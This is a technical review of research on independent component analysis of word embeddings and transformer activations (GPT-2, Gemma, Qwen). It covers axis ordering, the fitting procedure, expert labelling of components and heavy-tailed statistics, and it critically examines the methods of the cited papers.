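| man | 0.679 | 0.720 |
| mother | 0.632 | 0.467 |
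| female | 0.575 | 0.518 |
| boy | 0.497 | 0.509 |

"Man" has a negative score on [female], so the product for that component was lowering its similarity, and removing it makes "man" the closest word. However, "female" loses much less similarity than "mother" and is still the fourth-closest word. The component therefore seems to represent wives, mothers and daughters more than being female in general, and removing it doesn't remove gender from the vector.

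The same method works on activations, where it can show why two uses of a word differ. The two BERT activations of the noun "shore" that score high on the sea axis also score high on [location], and their cosine is 0.299. The activation of the verb in "shore up" has cosines of only 0.054 and 0.128 with them, and its large scores are on [control] and [causative verbs].

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira repeated the "ultraviolet light" example with a sentence about tanning salons. A single [light] component contributed 0.388 of a cosine of 0.699 in the language model Pythia-160m, and 0.186 of 0.576 in GPT-2. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because they made sure that the 50,000 activations included sentences with "ultraviolet" and then chose the occurrences of the two words with the highest average cosine. Eight of the ten top tokens on Pythia's [light] axis are occurrences of "light"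 or "ultraviolet", so the component may represent little besides these two words.

### Putting the axes in order

Sorting ICA's axes by skewness puts unrelated topics next to each other. *Axis Tour* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2024) orders the ICA axes of GloVe embeddings so that adjacent axes have similar meanings.

This requires a measure of similarity between axes. The axes are perpendicular, so the cosine between any two of them is zero. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira represent each axis by an "axis embedding", which is the average vector of its top 100 words after each word's vector is scaled to length 1. An axis embedding has scores on all 300 components, so the embeddings of two axes are similar if the top words of one also tend to score high on the other, or if both sets of words score high on a third axis.

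Finding the best order is then a travelling-salesman problem, where the goal is the shortest route that visits each of the 300 axes once and returns to the start. The distance between two axes is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. A standard solver, LKH, finds a good route in about a second. Cutting the route between its two least similar neighbours turns it into a list.

One stretch of the Axis Tour order runs from Serbia and Croatia through Russia, the Czech Republic and Poland, Germany, France, Canada and Australia to English towns and then football leagues. The average cosine between neighbouring axis embeddings is 0.244, compared with 0.017 when the axes are sorted by skewness. Axis Tour maximises this average, so a separate judgement of relatedness is a better test. Yamagiwa and colleagues gave four GPT models the top ten words of each axis and asked which was more closely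 related to it, the next axis in the Axis Tour order or the next by skewness. All four models chose the Axis Tour neighbour more often. However, an axis has at most two neighbours in a list, so related axes can still end up far apart.

### Merging neighbouring axes

If neighbouring axes have similar meanings, merging them should lose less information than discarding some of them. To reduce 300 dimensions to p, Yamagiwa and colleagues divide the list into p runs of equal length, or as close to equal as possible. The new score of a word on a run is

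t = Σ wₗtₗ, with wₗ = γₗ^(1/3) / √(Σ γₘ^(2/3)),

where tₗ is the word's score on axis l, γₗ is the skewness of that axis, and the sums run over the axes in the run. More skewed axes get more weight, on the assumption that they are more meaningful, and the cube root limits the effect of outliers. Two axes with skewness 8 and 1 get weights of 0.89 and 0.45. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so the new scores still have variance 1.

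They compared the merged vectors with the first p principal components and with the first p ICA axes in random order or sorted by skewness. The tests were analogies, word similarity and categorisation, which checks whether clusters of word vectors match known categories:

| Test | Dimensions (p) | PCA | Random order | Skewness order | Axis Tour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 20 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
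| | 100 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Similarity | 5 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| | 20 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| | 100 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Categorisation | 20 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| | 100 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Axis Tour has a large lead on word similarity with few dimensions. At p = 20, however, it falls slightly behind PCA on analogies, and it scores only 0.11 on common countries and their capitals, compared with 0.37 for PCA. Merging explains this well, because with 20 runs of 15 axes, the seven axes from Serbia to Australia all fall into the second run and their scores become a single number. That number still shows that a word is related to one of these countries, which helps with similarity, but it hardly distinguishes Paris from Berlin.

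Axis Tour's lead over the other two ICA orders could come from its ordering of the axes or from merging them, since the other two discard axes instead. At p = 20, a random selection has a 93% chance of leaving out [spectrum], the axis on which "ultraviolet" scores highest. Merging would preserve part of that score even if the axes were in random order. Merging randomly ordered axes with the same weights would show how much the tour's ordering contributes.

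*SCDTour* (Aida and Bollegala, 2025) adapts the idea to detect changes in word meaning over time. It orders and merges the axes based partly on how much each one contributes to such changes. Aida and Bollegala report that a small number of merged axes detects changes at least as well as the full vectors.

### Can ICA predict how good an embedding model is?

Modern embedding models assign one vector to a sentence or passage, and developers compare these models on collections of tasks such as the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). In *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's score on a task is related to the geometry of its vectors. They tested 25 models, including Gemini Embedding, Qwen3-Embedding and several small English-only models, on tasks built from pairs of texts, such as a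 sentence and its translation.

For each model and data set, Myntti and colleagues fitted ICA with only 32 components to the vectors of both texts in every pair. They then took the absolute difference between the two texts on each component and averaged it over all pairs. If English and French sentences differ mainly along one direction, one component should have a much larger average difference than the others. They call this a peak and measure it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all 32 average differences are equal and close to 1 if one component accounts for all of the difference.

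They compared this measure with a simpler one that doesn't use ICA: how many of their ten nearest neighbours the two texts of a pair have in common. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with MTEB scores across models, without task instructions added to the texts:

| Data set | Pairs | ICA peak | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tatoeba, 10 languages | Sentence and translation | 0.796 to 0.945 | 0.888 to 0.968 |
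| ARCChallenge | Question and answer | 0.810 | 0.890 |
| WebFAQ, 13 languages | Question and answer | −0.158 to 0.756 | 0.620 to 0.953 |
| SummEval | Document and summary | 0.178 | 0.643 |
| RTE3, 4 languages | Statement and contradiction | 0.414 to 0.706 | −0.230 to 0.389 |

Shared neighbours predict the scores better on every data set except RTE3. The ICA result on WebFAQ, which covers only 18 of the models, also depends on the number of components. For Persian, the correlation is −0.158 with 32 components and −0.552 with 64. Myntti and colleagues chose 32 and 64 because ICA gave no clear peaks or failed to converge with more components.

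The high correlations for translation partly reflect the choice of models. Eight of the 25 score below 45 on MTEB's multilingual leaderboard, and the other 17 score above 47. If translation scores split the models the same way, a measure that separated the two groups but ranked models randomly within each would have an average rank correlation of about 0.65 with those scores.

It is also unclear how much the peak reflects a language direction. Every component has variance 1, so a component that is +1 for all English sentences and −1 for all Greek ones gives a difference of 2 between translations in any model. The peak's relative height then depends on how close translations are on the other components. The Gini coefficient is 0.21 if they differ by 0.2 on each of the other 31, but only 0.02 if they differ by about 1.13, as unrelated Gaussian scores do on average. A large Gini coefficient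 can therefore mean only that translations have similar vectors, which is nearly what the translation task measures.

An experiment by Myntti and colleagues supports this explanation. They shuffled the translations so that each sentence had the wrong partner, then recomputed the differences with the same ICA components. Shuffling leaves the overall difference between the languages intact, but for Greek the correlation with MTEB scores fell from 0.904 to 0.218. The best models' Gini coefficients fell the most. Myntti and colleagues conclude that on this task ICA captures information specific to each pair. On the English part of RTE3, shuffling hardly changed the correlation (0.414 before, 0.436 after). For RTE3, MTEB gives higher scores to models that place contradictory texts far apart, so a general separation between the two sides is enough.

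The peak is fairly reproducible. Myntti and colleagues ran ICA eight times on the translation data for four models, and the Gini coefficient barely changed between runs. The peak component was stable in all ten languages for two of the models, in nine for the third and in seven for the fourth. They chose ICA over sparse autoencoders partly because it requires less computation, since the study needed a separate fit for each of 1,450 combinations of model, data set and instruction setting. Running the same analysis on 32 principal components would require even less, and would show whether the ICA rotation improves the prediction.

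## How is ICA fitted to transformer activations, and what do the components respond to?

ICA often fails to converge on transformer vectors. Li and colleagues got no result for BERT, and Myntti and colleagues used only 32 or 64 components, partly because larger fits didn't converge. Liu and Han tried to fit as many components as the activations have dimensions, then had experts label a random sample of the components. They used GPT-2 Small (12 layers, 768 dimensions), Gemma 2 2B (26 layers, 2,304 dimensions) and Qwen 3.5 2B Base.

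They ran each model on documents from Pile-10k, a small public sample of a large training corpus, and cut each document off after 1,024 tokens. They recorded the residual stream after every layer at one million randomly chosen token positions. Each activation therefore reflects all the text that came before the token. They fitted ICA separately to each layer and to the token embeddings, the fixed vectors the model starts with before it adds any context. An embedding matrix has one row per vocabulary token, which gives 50,257 rows for GPT-2, 256,000 for Gemma and 248,320 for Qwen.

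### Why plain FastICA stalls

The first obstacle to fitting ICA is that a few tokens have enormous activations. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), the extreme values occur in a few fixed coordinates, mostly at the first token of a text or at delimiters. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama and Qwen models they often exceed the usual scale by several orders of magnitude.

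Such tokens distort whitening. Suppose that ordinary activations have length 1 and that one in 1,000 has length 50. The rare ones contribute 0.001 × 50² = 2.5 to the average squared length, and the others contribute about 1. The covariance matrix then depends more on one token in 1,000 than on the other 999. FastICA's tanh doesn't solve this, because it limits each token's weight in an update to 1, but the algorithm multiplies that weight by the whitened vector, which can be very long.

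The second obstacle is the stopping rule. Standard implementations compute 1 minus the absolute cosine between each axis's old and new positions, and Liu and Han require this value to fall below 0.0001, a turn of about 0.8 degrees. The usual rule accepts a fit only when every axis passes, which is hard to achieve with 768 axes. If each axis independently had a 1% chance of failing, all 768 would pass in only about 1 case in 2,000, whereas 32 axes would all pass in 72% of cases. Liu and Han observed that a few slow or oscillating components could make a whole layer fail. Some of these may lie in nearly Gaussian parts of the space, though they don't test this.

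### Three changes to the fitting procedure

Liu and Han divide each activation vector by its length before centring and whitening. This row normalisation gives every vector the same length, so tokens with massive activations no longer dominate the covariance.

They also relax the stopping rule. If some axes are still moving when the iterations run out, they accept the layer if at least 95% of the axes have settled. They keep the unsettled components but mark them as unstable. In a GPT-2 layer with 768 components, up to 38 can be unstable.

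If a layer fails even this test, they halve the number of components and refit until the layer passes or the number would drop below 16. For GPT-2, the sequence is 768, 384, 192, 96, 48, 24.

The table gives the number of GPT-2's 12 layers that passed with the full 768 components:

| Activations per layer | Raw, all settled | Normalised, all settled | Raw, 95% fallback | Normalised, 95% fallback |
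|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

At one million activations, the number of accepted layers rises from 2 to 10, and total iterations across all layers fall from 3,492 to 2,741. Six of the eight additional layers pass under the strict rule with row normalisation alone, and the other two pass only under the looser rule.

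Row normalisation helps less consistently than the last row of the table suggests. At 100,000 activations it adds no layers. Under the strict rule, the count for raw activations goes from 2 to 7 and back to 2 over two tenfold increases in data, so chance differences between runs may be large. Repeated runs from different starting axes would measure these differences, but Liu and Han give only one count per setting.

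Convergence also does not show that a component is real, as the first row of the table illustrates. In whitened data with d dimensions and n tokens, the squared length of a token's vector is d on average, and the squared scores of all tokens on any one axis add up to n. An axis pointing at a typical token therefore gets d/n of its variance from that token. With 768 dimensions and 1,000 tokens, this share is 77%. Nearly every token then has its own extremely non-Gaussian axis, and FastICA can converge to such axes without finding anything that would recur in other text. With one million tokens, the share is below 0.1%, so this kind of overfitting is no longer a concern.

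Halving the number of components also limits which directions ICA can find. When FastICA looks for fewer components than there are dimensions, standard implementations keep only the highest-variance principal axes at the whitening step. ICA is supposed to find directions regardless of their variance, but it can't find any that PCA has already dropped.

The component numbers in the annotation study suggest that halving was common in Gemma. Gemma's activations have 2,304 coordinates, but all 47 components randomly sampled from its residual stream have numbers below 900. If most layers had kept all 2,304 components, about 60% of the sampled numbers should have been above 900. So the Gemma results probably come from fits with 1,152 components or fewer.

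Liu and Han later released new fits for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. The model card *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2* reports the full 768 components in each of the 12 layers, fitted on 5.47 million tokens with exactly 20 iterations per layer. *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* reports all 2,304 components in each of the 26 layers, fitted on one million tokens with 50 iterations per layer, leaving out the special token that marks the start of a text. Both releases use row normalisation. In the GPT-2 experiment above, even the best setting took an average of 228 iterations per layer at one million activations. Neither card gives convergence figures, so it is unclear how many of the new components had converged.

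### What row normalisation discards

Row normalisation maps activations with the same direction to the same point, whatever their lengths. Transformer layers also normalise their input, so the discarded length has little direct effect on what the next layer computes. But it does affect how far that layer can turn the residual stream. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns a stream of length 10 by 5.7 degrees, but a stream of length 100 by only 0.6 degrees. ICA on normalised activations can't distinguish these two cases.

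Dividing each activation by its length also makes a score reflect a feature's share of the activation more than its absolute amount. Suppose an activation consists of two perpendicular features with lengths 4 and 3. Dividing by the total length of 5 gives them lengths of 0.8 and 0.6. If the second feature grows to 8, the total length becomes 8.94, and the first feature drops from 0.8 to 0.45, although its length before division is still 4.

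Dividing activations by their length makes independence harder to interpret. Features constrained to a fixed total length can't vary entirely independently. But if raw activations differ in overall length, all their features grow and shrink together, and the division removes that dependence. ICA Lens doesn't measure which effect is larger, but it lists the geometry of normalised activations as an open question under *Future projects*.

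Row normalisation also doesn't remove the tokens with massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* explains that the models' own normalisation turns these tokens into nearly identical vectors with few large coordinates. Dividing each row by its length should have a similar effect, so these tokens probably form a tight cluster that one component could single out.

### Reading and writing directions

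Liu and Han keep two matrices for each layer. If K is the whitening matrix and W the rotation, the reading matrix is

R = WK.

Multiplying a normalised, centred activation by R gives its component scores. The writing matrix D is the pseudoinverse of R, which is the ordinary inverse when there are as many components as dimensions. Each column of D is a writing direction, and adding it to an activation raises the matching component's score by 1 and leaves the others unchanged.

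The reading and writing directions can differ greatly in activations, because some principal axes have far more variance than others. Suppose two principal axes have standard deviations of 10 and 1, and a component lies halfway between them after whitening. Reading divides by the standard deviations and writing multiplies by them, so the reading direction is proportional to (0.1, 1) and the writing direction to (10, 1), which are 79 degrees apart. Using the reading direction to change this component would mostly push the activation along the low-variance axis, to values the model rarely produces.

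Liu and Han use the reading directions to find examples, label components and train classifiers. They use the writing directions to edit activations and to compare components with SAE decoder directions, since these are also writing directions.

Editing is less exact in a layer with half as many components as dimensions. With 1,152 components for 2,304 dimensions, rebuilding the activation from its scores loses whatever lay outside the retained subspace. The edit also takes place in the normalised space, so the activation's original length must be supplied separately. In ICA Lens, Liu and Han list as an open question whether the pseudoinverse is accurate enough for stable edits outside benchmarks.

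### Labelling 150 components

To find out what the components respond to, Liu and Han drew 50 converged components at random from each model, including its embedding layer. Expert annotators labelled one side of each component, the side with the largest absolute score. The labelling went as follows:

1. The annotator looked up the component's effective receptive field (ERF), the average number of tokens, ending at the target token, needed to reproduce its response. A low value means that the token itself and a few words before it are usually enough to find the pattern.
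2. They read the highest-scoring examples. If the pattern was unclear, they also read examples with middling scores, scores near zero and scores of the opposite sign.
3. They proposed a label, wrote sentences that should activate the component and similar sentences that shouldn't, and ran both through the model.
4. If the component depended on context, they removed the earlier text step by step and watched when the response disappeared.
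5. They revised the label until it fitted all of this evidence, then recorded their confidence and the type of pattern.

They gave a label to 142 of the 150 components, and had high confidence in 127 of the labels:

| Model | High | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

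The types add up to 143 because the annotators also assigned one to an unclear Gemma component:

| Type | Components | What the component responds to | Example of a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 54 | Mainly which token it is | Very |
| Phrase | 33 | A short local construction | Because of, As a result of |
| Sentence | 20 | The structure or topic of a sentence | If-condition |
| Global | 15 | The genre or subject of the text | Immigration policy discussion |
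| Form | 11 | Spelling or another surface feature | Letter Z |
| Long-range | 7 | Distant earlier words or repetitions | Repetition of prefix |
| Position | 2 | The position of the token | Early document position |
| Sophisticated | 1 | A more conditional pattern | Refer back to one of two recently introduced alternatives |

Of the 143 components, 98 respond to words, phrases or spelling, so many components detect something that a simple text search could find. The others are more informative about the model because they depend on a sentence or more of context.

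One component in GPT-2's first layer illustrates the tests. The annotators labelled its negative side "After". These are its scores at the word in bold:

| Sentence | Score | Rank among all components |
|---|---|---|
| I went outside to play **after** I finished my homework. | −22.4 | 1 |
| The puppy ran **after** the ball. | −22.7 | 1 |
| I went outside to play **when** I finished my homework. | −1.0 | 18 |
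| The puppy ran **through** the ball. | +1.5 | 21 |

The scores have variance 1, so "after" lies more than 22 standard deviations from the mean. If the squares of the other 767 scores averaged 1, this component would make up 40% of the squared length of the token's whitened vector. The negative sign is arbitrary. The scores are nearly equal even though "after" means "later than" in the first sentence and "in pursuit of" in the second, so at this early layer the component responds to the word rather than its meaning.

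A component labelled "Gaming language", in the eleventh of GPT-2's 12 layers, depends on the context instead. It scores 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon and 16.4 on a sentence about a tank and its healers. Sentences with the same grammar, but about a dinner and a manager's workload, score 0.2 and −0.3.

### How reliable are the labels?

A second expert checked each of the 127 high-confidence labels by examining the component and its label, writing new sentences for and against the label, and scoring from 0 to 10 how well the results supported it. The expert judged 121 labels to be supported and 6 to be partly supported, and gave 112 a score of at least 8.

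However, the second expert saw the first label before testing it. The audit can therefore catch a label whose predictions fail, but it doesn't measure whether two people would independently give a component the same label. The scoring was also lenient. The label "Scientific research, Citation" scored 9, although the second expert narrowed it to the full stop that ends a title in a list of scientific references. The first annotators' own tests had already suggested that the label was too broad. Taken literally, it implies a response to both a reference to a well-known machine-learning paper and an ordinary sentence about the same paper, but the component's value was −16.0 on the reference and only +0.1 on the sentence.

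The preprint and its appendices don't mention blinding, so the annotators presumably knew that they were looking at ICA components. Liu and Han also didn't have anyone label random directions, principal components or SAE features under the same protocol, so there is no baseline for the 142 labels out of 150. A baseline is especially important here because the protocol lets annotators revise a label until it fits. Musil and Mareček's intruder test used word2vec's original coordinates as a baseline.

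Even without a control, the prompt tests are good evidence that components such as this one are highly selective. The highest of a million scores along a Gaussian direction would be about 5, so a random direction that looked Gaussian could not give every "after" a score of 22. The tests are much weaker evidence that ICA is what makes directions easy to label, because principal components and SAE features can also have extreme scores. To test that claim, one could mix ICA components, principal components, SAE features and random directions, hide their origin from the annotators, and compare how many of each kind get a label that holds up.

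The annotators also chose their own test sentences after studying the component. In a stricter test, a second person would see only the label and predict which of several hundred randomly chosen tokens score high. This would expose labels that are too broad or too narrow.

The sample is also biased because it excludes components that had not converged, though the direct effect is small. If 5% of all components were unstable and none could be labeled, the share with a label would fall from 95% to 90%, and the share with high confidence from 85% to 80%. The components missing from halved layers could matter more, particularly in Gemma, where half or more of the possible components may be missing from the inventory.

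Convergence is also a weaker requirement than stability across runs, which Li and colleagues tested in word embeddings. Liu and Han don't report how many of their components recur when FastICA starts from different axes.

### Four occurrences of "bank"

The audit covers components one at a time, but each activation is the sum of many components. To show how they combine, Liu and Han wrote a short paragraph in which "bank" occurs four times. A woman named Maya deposits a check at a bank and later sits on a grassy bank beside a river. She then thinks about the two uses of the word, first a bank with counters and vaults, then "a bank of earth holding the river in place".

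In GPT-2's embedding layer, the four occurrences have identical components. The largest carry labels such as "Bank, Mortgage", "A Room or Place" and "Letter B". By layer 8 (counting from 0), the context has separated them:

| Meaning | Words just before "bank" | Five largest components in layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | Maya stopped at the | Financial; Place, Building; Early document position; Follows "the"; Dollar, Euro |
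| River | sitting on the grassy | Water; Follows "on"; Financial; Place, Building; Place, Location |
| Financial | first a | Financial; Follows "a"; Place, Building; no label; Water |
| River | then a | Place, Building; Follows "a"; Financial; Repetition; Company, Brand |

The last row lists "Financial" and "Company, Brand" for a river bank because GPT-2 processes text from left to right. Its activation for this "bank" can't depend on "of earth", which comes later, and the words just before it are about counters, accounts and vaults. The components reflect the text up to that point, not the meaning a person assigns after reading the whole sentence.

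A careful reader might still have guessed the river from "first a bank with counters", because the phrase "then a" signals a contrast. GPT-2 Small's largest components show no sign of such a guess. In layer 8, "Water" is among the top five for the second financial bank but not for the second river bank. The results are similar for Qwen, a much larger model. In its layer 18, a component for checking accounts is among the top five at both financial banks and at the last river bank, but not at the grassy one. In layer 12, however, one of the largest components at the last "bank" is labeled "Homonym", so Qwen may represent there that the word has more than one meaning.

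Liu and Han conclude from the first occurrence that GPT-2 uses the words "Maya stopped at the" to begin disambiguating "bank". The evidence for this is thin, because the embedding already has a large component for banks and mortgages, and the financial meaning may be the model's default. "Financial" is also among the top five components at all four occurrences in layers 6 and 8, including the grassy bank. The grassy bank is the clearer case of disambiguation. In layer 10, its largest components concern sitting, body movement and being on something, and "Investment", which appears at the other three occurrences, is absent.

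These labels describe the scene more than the word. The activation combines components for water, places, posture and the preceding preposition, and a person has to infer "river bank" from them because no single component represents it.

Liu and Han followed component 67 of layer 6, labeled "Financial", through two sentences to check whether it only detects the word "bank". Its score stays near zero throughout a sentence about studying in a library. In a sentence about Maya's visit to the bank, it rises at "bank" and remains high near "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". A second component, 273, peaks near "to study" in the library sentence and also responds when Maya stops at the bank and waits in line to do something. It seems to track arriving somewhere for a purpose. If the annotators had looked only at its highest-scoring token, they might have mistaken it for a detector of the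 word "to".

This example has the same weakness as "ultraviolet light" in the previous section. It is one paragraph written for the purpose, so it can't show how often the components separate word senses. A larger test would measure the "Financial" score at hundreds of occurrences of "bank" whose meaning is clear from the earlier text, and check how well the score predicts the meaning. Some large components also have no label, including three of the five largest at the grassy "bank" in Gemma's layer 15.

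### Components of the token embeddings

Vectors in Qwen's embedding layer don't depend on context, like static word vectors. Liu and Han looked up the five largest components in this layer for words like those in the well-known analogy king − man + woman ≈ queen. "King" and "queen" share a component labelled "Royal". "Queen" also has large scores on "Woman, Female" and "Letter Q", while "king" has large scores on "Letter K", a component for word form and one for common tokens.

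Other pairs divide differently. "Father" and "mother" share "Parent" and components for children, but "father" has "Men, Male" while "mother" has "Woman, Female" and "Birth, Pregnancy". "Brother" and "sister" combine "Friend", "Son, Daughter" and "Parent", with no component for siblings among their largest. "Actor" and "actress" share components for acting and film, but only "actress" has a large gender component.

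This asymmetry may reflect usage, since "actor" can refer to a woman but "actress" can't refer to a man. However, the lists contain only five components per word, so a male component could be just below the cutoff for "king" or "actor". Checking this would require the full set of scores.

The letter components help explain why the analogy is only approximate. If we ignore row normalisation, subtracting one embedding from another also subtracts their scores on each component. Adding the difference between "woman" and "man" to "king" should raise "Woman, Female" and leave "Royal" unchanged, as the analogy requires. But there is no reason for this to lower "Letter K" or raise "Letter Q", so the result still differs from "queen" on both. The model receives each token as a number, not as a string of letters, so to have these components it must have learned something about spelling from the way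 tokens occur in text.

The embedding fit also gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, whether it is "the" or a rare fragment of code, whereas the residual-stream fits weight tokens by how often they occur. Yamagiwa and colleagues weighted their word vectors by frequency for the same analysis. Without this weighting, rare tokens have much more influence on the axes, which may be one reason why a component for common words is among the largest for "bank" in both Gemma and Qwen.

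## How heavy-tailed are the coordinates, and what does that show?

GPT-2's "After" component scores about 22 standard deviations from the mean at the word "after", and Liu and Han give its excess kurtosis as 298. A simple model makes this number easier to picture. Suppose a coordinate has one value ("on") for a share p of all tokens and another ("off") for the rest. Its excess kurtosis is then

1/(p(1 − p)) − 6,

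or about 1/p − 5 when p is small:

| Tokens for which the coordinate is on | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | −2 |
| 1 in 5 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 10 | 5.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 95 |
| 1 in 300 | 295 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 995 |

By this formula, a value of 298 corresponds to about one token in 300.

Kurtosis cannot detect some properties. A property that applies to about 21% of tokens has zero excess kurtosis, the same as a Gaussian. FastICA's own measure would barely distinguish it from a Gaussian either, since the average of log cosh is 0.367 for such a coordinate and 0.375 for a Gaussian. Both measures favour rare properties over common ones, however important the common ones may be to the model.

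Real components are not simple switches. A coordinate that is on for one token in 300 would have an on-value of 17 standard deviations, but "after" scores over 22. A better model lets the on tokens account for only a share v of the variance and gives all other tokens Gaussian scores. The excess kurtosis is then about

v²/p + 3(1 − v)² − 3.

With an on-value of 22.5, a kurtosis of 298 implies that the component is on for about one token in 850 and that these tokens account for 59% of its variance. The estimate of one in 300 is therefore an upper limit on how often the component is on.

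### The spiky cloud of word embeddings

Yamagiwa and colleagues measured how far each axis of their text8 embeddings departs from a Gaussian, using skewness, excess kurtosis, and FastICA's objective with two contrast functions, log cosh and −exp(−u²/2). They compared the ICA axes with the PCA axes, the original coordinates and a Gaussian variable. The ICA axes were far less Gaussian than the PCA axes.

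The ICA and PCA vectors are the same cloud of points, rotated. In scatterplots of two ICA axes, most words sit in a dense core near the origin, with long arms extending along the axes. Yamagiwa and colleagues call this shape spiky. Scatterplots of two PCA axes are much rounder, except for the first few axes, which mainly separate frequent words from rare ones. The ICA axes show no pronounced pattern related to word frequency.

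They found the same spikes in the fastText vectors of all seven languages:

| Language | Mean skewness | Median skewness | Mean excess kurtosis | Median excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.25 | 1.84 | 129.63 | 30.12 |
| Spanish | 2.50 | 1.84 | 54.43 | 24.18 |
| Russian | 2.49 | 1.75 | 48.65 | 22.63 |
| Arabic | 2.06 | 1.50 | 57.03 | 23.58 |
| Hindi | 1.53 | 1.01 | 35.70 | 20.08 |
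| Chinese | 1.38 | 1.34 | 15.62 | 11.84 |
| Japanese | 2.13 | 1.88 | 58.38 | 21.31 |

Mean kurtosis is well above the median, especially in English, so a few axes have extremely heavy tails. The median describes a typical axis better.

The skewness values are all positive partly because Yamagiwa and colleagues flip every axis with negative skewness. Even pure noise would have a positive average skewness after this step, but typically only about 0.01 for 50,000 Gaussian values.

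Skewness and kurtosis together describe an axis better than either does alone. For a coordinate with only two values, on and off, the square of the skewness equals the excess kurtosis plus 2. An English axis of this kind with the median kurtosis of 30 would have a skewness of 5.7, but the median skewness is only 1.84. An axis could fit both medians if it had long tails on both sides, which partly cancel in the skewness, or if it had a single spike of very few words. For example, if 21 of the 50,000 words scored 16.5 and the rest were Gaussian, the axis would have about the right skewness and kurtosis, and the spike would account for only 11% of its variance. A name based on the top words of such an axis would describe a real group but leave out the other 89% of the variance.

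### Directions in language model activations

Liu and Han computed the excess kurtosis of a million row-normalised activations per layer along 32,768 random directions, the decoder directions of public SAEs, and the reading directions of their ICA components. In all three models, the activations were close to Gaussian along the random directions, had heavier tails along the SAE directions, and had the heaviest tails along the ICA directions.

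They also list the kurtosis of each of the 150 components that experts labelled. Five of these come from embedding layers. For the other 145, the medians by depth are as follows, with layers counted from 0:

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49 (layers 0–3) | 16 (4–7) | 18 (8–11) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 25 (0–8) | 10 (9–17) | 16 (18–25) |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | about 31 (0–7) | 16 (8–15) | about 20 (16–23) |

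Each median comes from only 11 to 20 components, so small differences between medians mean little, but the early layers have the heaviest tails in all three models. The individual values range from −1.1 to 298.

The ranking of ICA above SAEs is less informative than it looks, because Liu and Han used the reading directions of the ICA components but the writing (decoder) directions of the SAE features. An SAE computes a feature's activation with its encoder, not by projecting onto the decoder direction, and that activation is zero on most tokens.

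A feature's activation can have a much higher excess kurtosis than the projection onto its decoder direction. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 1,000, where it adds 5 to the projection, while other features add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The projection's excess kurtosis is only about 0.6. If the encoder removed the noise perfectly, the feature's activation would have an excess kurtosis of 995. The comparison therefore doesn't show that ICA components are more selective than SAE features. Testing that would require comparing the component scores with the SAE's feature activations on the same tokens.

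### How much context does a component need?

A heavy tail means that a component responds strongly to a few tokens, but not whether it responds to the words themselves or to their context. Liu and Han measure this with the effective receptive field (ERF), which they compute in these steps:

1. Find the token with the component's largest absolute score and note the sign.
2. Collect all tokens whose score has the same sign and is more than half as large. There are usually about 20.
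3. For each of these tokens, delete all the earlier text and run the model on the token alone. Then restore the earlier text one token at a time, up to a total length of 11.
4. Record the shortest length at which the component has its original sign and ranks among the 15 largest components at that token. If no length succeeds, record 11.
5. Average the recorded lengths.

The "after" component has an ERF of 1.0, since the word alone is enough to activate it. The "gaming language" component has an ERF of 3.2. A Gemma component that responds when the text refers back to one of two recently introduced alternatives has an ERF of 8.6.

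Because the ERF is an average, it can hide a mixture of short and long contexts. If the word alone is enough for 12 of 20 tokens and 11 tokens of text are not enough for the other eight, the ERF is 5, although none of the examples needs five tokens. The ERF also understates how much context the broadest components use, because the count is capped at 11.

In the early layers, most components need only the token itself or a few tokens, though some already depend on context. Later layers have more components with medium and long ERFs, but many components there still respond to single words. The change is gradual, but components with the longest ERFs are often most common in the middle layers.

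Components with heavier tails tend to have shorter ERFs. The rank correlation between ERF and excess kurtosis is between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Liu and Han's explanation is that a single word or spelling produces a sharp response, whereas a broad topic produces a more even one. There are clear exceptions, such as a Gemma component for citation markers that has an excess kurtosis of 94 and an ERF of 7.5.

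Part of the correlation may come from the rule in step 4, which uses a component's rank rather than the size of its score. GPT-2's component for scientific references reaches −16.0 on one reference. It scores only −2.1 on a control sentence about a fictional patent, which the annotators expected not to activate it, but it still ranks 14th. The ERF rule would count a score like this as a full recovery, so a component with a peak of 16 can lose almost 90% of its response and still pass, while one with a peak of 4 can lose only about half. High-kurtosis components tend to have higher peaks, so the rule gives them shorter ERFs even if they depend on context just as much. Requiring a fixed share of the original score, such as half, would remove this bias.

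### Are heavy-tailed directions easier to label?

Evidence for a link between kurtosis and interpretability first came from SAE features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) automatically scored the interpretability of features of small Pythia models. GPT-4 read five text fragments that strongly activated a feature and wrote an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the feature's activation on each token of ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random. The feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

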